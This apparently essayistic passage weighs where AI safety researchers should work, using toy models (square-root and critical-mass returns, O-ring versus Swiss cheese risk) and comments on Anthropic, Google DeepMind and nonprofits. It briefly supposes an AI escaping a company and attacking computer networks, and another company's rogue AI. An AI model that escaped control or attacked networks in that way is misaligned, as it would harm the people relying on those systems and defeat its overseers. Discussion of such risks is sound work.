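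One commenter also defended Google DeepMind, pointing out that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had supported a "CERN for AI", an international project named after the European physics laboratory. DeepMind's governance team had also written about international coordination, while Anthropic had said very little about it. The commenter admitted that Google has the final say, and had the impression that Google was neutral on or opposed to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Anthropic had eventually said that the bill's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Another commenter argued that published research is useful wherever people do it, so a company's culture matters less to someone who mainly publishes.

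Events since then have mostly gone against Xu's forecast. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google's best models often ranked outside the top five on performance leaderboards, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and some Chinese companies. It also suggested that a researcher who left Google DeepMind for Anthropic had gone for the science rather than the money. But Google still has its chips, so it could catch up. If it takes the lead, its fairly small safety team will matter a great deal.

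### Adding to Anthropic's lead

In June 2026 the machine-learning researcher Andreas Kirsch urged strong researchers to join Anthropic to extend its lead. A lead is useful if the company in front is also the most careful, because it can spend the extra time on safety. A company two months ahead can delay a model by two months for testing without falling behind, and a six-month lead allows much longer tests.

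The argument for extending Anthropic's lead only works if Anthropic would spend the extra time on safety and its rivals wouldn't speed up in response. The pretraining delay of November 2026 is some evidence for the first assumption. The second is more doubtful, since Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Kirsch's advice also applies better to capabilities researchers than to safety researchers, who extend a lead only indirectly, for example by making a model reliable enough to release sooner.

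A very large lead could be dangerous even if the company holding it is careful. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines a more extreme case, in which Western AGI efforts become a single project. It lists greater concentration of power as one consequence, and discusses how well a single project could use market mechanisms and checks and balances. It also covers the possibility that one project would provoke larger and earlier attacks. Anthropic has competitors, but they can restrain it less as its lead grows.

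Shlegeris gives nearly the opposite advice to Kirsch's, at least for people who implement safety measures. In the discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, he wrote that one more such person adds much less at Anthropic, because many people there would already try to introduce reasonable measures. Depending on their skills, he usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff. But he thought Anthropic could still be a good choice for someone whose research other companies can use.

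Returns may diminish quickly as a company adds people who install safety measures, and more slowly, if at all, as it adds people who invent them. An engineer who is good at getting monitoring systems running could do more good at xAI, while a researcher looking for a new kind of monitoring might do more at Anthropic.

### A hundred researchers and four companies

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the shape of the returns. Suppose 100 safety researchers are choosing between four otherwise identical companies.

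If the benefit at each company is the square root of its number of safety researchers, splitting 100 researchers evenly among four companies gives a total benefit of 4 × √25 = 20, while putting them all in one gives √100 = 10. If all 100 were at one company, the next researcher would add about 0.05 by joining them and 1 by joining a company that had none.

Now suppose there is a critical-mass effect. The benefit at a company with n researchers is

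n² / (n² + 60²)

In this model, a company with n safety researchers gets a benefit of n²/(n² + 60²), which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off towards 1. A company with 60 researchers gets half of the maximum. If 100 researchers are split evenly among four companies, each company gets 625/4,225, or about 0.15, for a total of about 0.59. Putting all 100 in one company gives 10,000/13,600, or about 0.74, which is more than the even split gives.

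But two groups of 50 would produce 0.82, more than either. With this formula, each new person adds more than the last only until a company has about 35 researchers. The next recruit adds about 0.010 at a company with 25 researchers, 0.004 at one with 100, and 0.0003 at one with none. So even a strong critical-mass effect can be a reason to join a medium-sized team rather than the largest one.

### O-rings and Swiss cheese

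Adding up the benefits assumes that good work at one company can make up for neglect at another. A commenter called kave replied to Xu that this kind of question depends on whether safety is more of an "O-ring process" or a "swiss-cheese process".

A rubber seal called an O-ring failed in 1986 and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, even though almost everything else on board was working. In the Swiss cheese model of accidents, each layer of protection has holes, but an accident happens only if the holes in all the layers line up.

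On an O-ring view of the AI industry, one careless company can cause a disaster however careful the others are. Suppose that each company is independently safe with probability 0.9 if it has at least five safety researchers and 0.6 if it has fewer. If 100 researchers are split 85/5/5/5 among four companies, all four companies are safe with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. If all 100 join one company, the probability falls to 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.19.

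If each company needs 25 safety researchers, the 85/5/5/5 split also gives only 0.19, and only an even split reaches 0.66. So if every company has to be safe, a larger critical mass is a reason to spread researchers more evenly, which is a problem for the argument that they should gather in one place. If each company needs 30, there aren't enough researchers to cover all four, and the best possible result is 0.44, from covering three.

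On a Swiss cheese view, the companies protect each other. For example, Karnofsky suggests that if several responsible companies have powerful models, they could use them to detect and counter another company's rogue AI. If a disaster happens only when all four companies fail, the chance of avoiding one is 0.9999 with the 85/5/5/5 split and 0.994 with everyone in one company. Spreading out is still slightly better, but the difference is so small that the quality of the research could easily matter more.

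| Result | 25/25/25/25 | 50/50/0/0 | 85/5/5/5 | 100/0/0/0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit, square root | 20 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 10 |
| Total benefit, n²/(n² + 60²) | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Chance all four are safe, minimum of 5 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Chance all four are safe, minimum of 25 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Chance at least one is safe, minimum of 5 | 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.9999 | 0.994 |

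The numbers in the last row are far too optimistic for real companies, which train similar models in similar ways and could all miss the same problem.

The right view probably depends on the danger. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so the O-ring view fits misuse fairly well. If an AI escapes from one company and attacks computer networks, other companies may have time to notice and help stop it, so that case is closer to the Swiss cheese view.

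kave was actually writing about safety inside a single company, where the O-ring view has the opposite implication. Suppose that a company is safe only if its training, testing and security all work, and that a new researcher can raise the chance that testing works from 0.5 to 0.9. If training and security each work with probability 0.9, the company's overall chance of being safe rises by 0.32. If they each work with probability 0.3, it rises by less than 0.04. The researcher would then do about nine times as much good at the careful company, and Anthropic's attraction would be less of a bias than Xu thought. kave added that someone who takes the O-ring view might be less excited about working at any frontier company.

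### Exports, replacements and the next leader

Exportable work strengthens the case for one large group and several small ones. In the version of the example with a minimum of five, suppose a group of 85 can develop a safety measure that a group of 25 can't. The measure raises a company's chance of being safe from 0.9 to 0.95, but only if the company has at least five safety researchers to install it. The chance that all four companies are safe is then 0.81 with the 85/5/5/5 split. It stays at 0.66 with an even split, because no group is large enough to develop the measure, and is 0.21 with everyone in one company, because the other three have nobody to install it.

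When Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, he said he would "continue the superalignment mission" there, working on scalable oversight and automated alignment research (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI could still read whatever his new team published, but it had lost one of the people best placed to get that research used at OpenAI.

Companies also have to be willing to use each other's work. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* reports Zarkesh's argument that Anthropic's example may have little effect on its rivals without trust and cooperation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body would have no government oversight. If it succeeds, researchers at the three companies could share methods more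 easily, but that wouldn't help at companies that don't join.

The case for spreading out is weaker if companies without safety specialists move their own engineers into the job, as Karnofsky expects, because those companies may then be safer than the example assumes. Suppose these engineers raise each such company's chance of being safe from 0.6 to 0.8. With all 100 specialists in one place, the chance that all four companies are safe rises from 0.19 to 0.46. Spreading out still gives 0.66, but the gap has shrunk by more than half, and it would disappear if the engineers were as good as the specialists.

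It also matters which company will build the first really dangerous model. Suppose that only the leading company's safety matters, and that each of the four companies is equally likely to lead. The leader is then safe with probability 0.68 if every researcher is in one company, compared with 0.90 under the 85/5/5/5 split. If researchers are 90% sure that their chosen company will lead, the probability with everyone in that company rises to 0.87, and they lose very little by concentrating. The mistaken forecasts about Google are a reason to doubt that anyone can be that sure several years ahead.

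Shlegeris's advice depends on which companies are ahead. If a careless company is clearly ahead, safer companies behind it should perhaps focus on research that the leader can use, rather than on the risks from their own models. If several companies are level and some are careless, safety staff at the careless ones should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company, and leave research that helps the whole field to people elsewhere.

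The most responsible company could change as well. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company that is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. A researcher who joins because of its reputation should therefore consider how easy it would be to leave. Moving from a rival to Anthropic can be harder. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that rivals have used strict non-compete agreements to keep elite researchers. These agreements are mostly unenforceable in California but can be binding in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

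### Governments and nonprofits

Xu thought that choosing between Anthropic and Google DeepMind probably mattered less than choosing between a frontier company and an employer outside the industry, such as a government institute, METR or Redwood Research. He warned that people who work for an AI company might later look "corrupted" to the public, especially after a serious AI accident. He compared them to someone who joins an oil company to reduce its emissions and loses the trust of climate campaigners. He didn't consider the safety staff at either company corrupt.

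A commenter asked for evidence and named three people who had moved out of companies successfully. Paul Christiano left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center and then joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the UK's AI Safety Institute. Beth Barnes, who had also worked at both companies, founded METR. Xu replied that he was worried about the future rather than the present. These careers show that a few years at a company can be good preparation for a job outside, so the first choice need not be permanent.

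People outside the companies can also work near other safety researchers without sharing an employer. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a visit to Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety that reportedly housed 15 to 20 organisations. Many were small groups working on one problem, but Redwood Research was there too, and the author found that sharing the space helped ideas spread between them. If small groups can get much of the benefit of a large one this way, critical mass is a weaker reason to join a company.

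Access to unreleased models has been harder to get, but Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says these evaluators will also report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of the company's research done by AI. Anthropic grants this access voluntarily, so it could still withdraw it.

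An outside evaluator can improve several companies at once, which matters a lot on the O-ring view. Suppose each of the four companies in the example has a 0.9 probability of being safe. A researcher who joins one company and raises its probability to 0.95 raises the chance that all four are safe from 0.66 to 0.69. An evaluator who raises every company's probability to only 0.92 raises that chance to 0.72. But this works only if the careless companies let the evaluator in, or a government makes them.

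Karnofsky suggests that people looking for safety jobs start with the organisations that have the most openings, perhaps leaning a little towards nonprofits because such a list will include too many companies. When several options look about equally valuable, he tells people to choose the one where they would thrive, since estimates of impact are too rough to separate them. This is sensible advice for one person, but if Xu is right that most safety researchers would enjoy working at Anthropic more, nearly everyone facing a close decision will end up there, and the field will become more concentrated even if nobody thinks it should.
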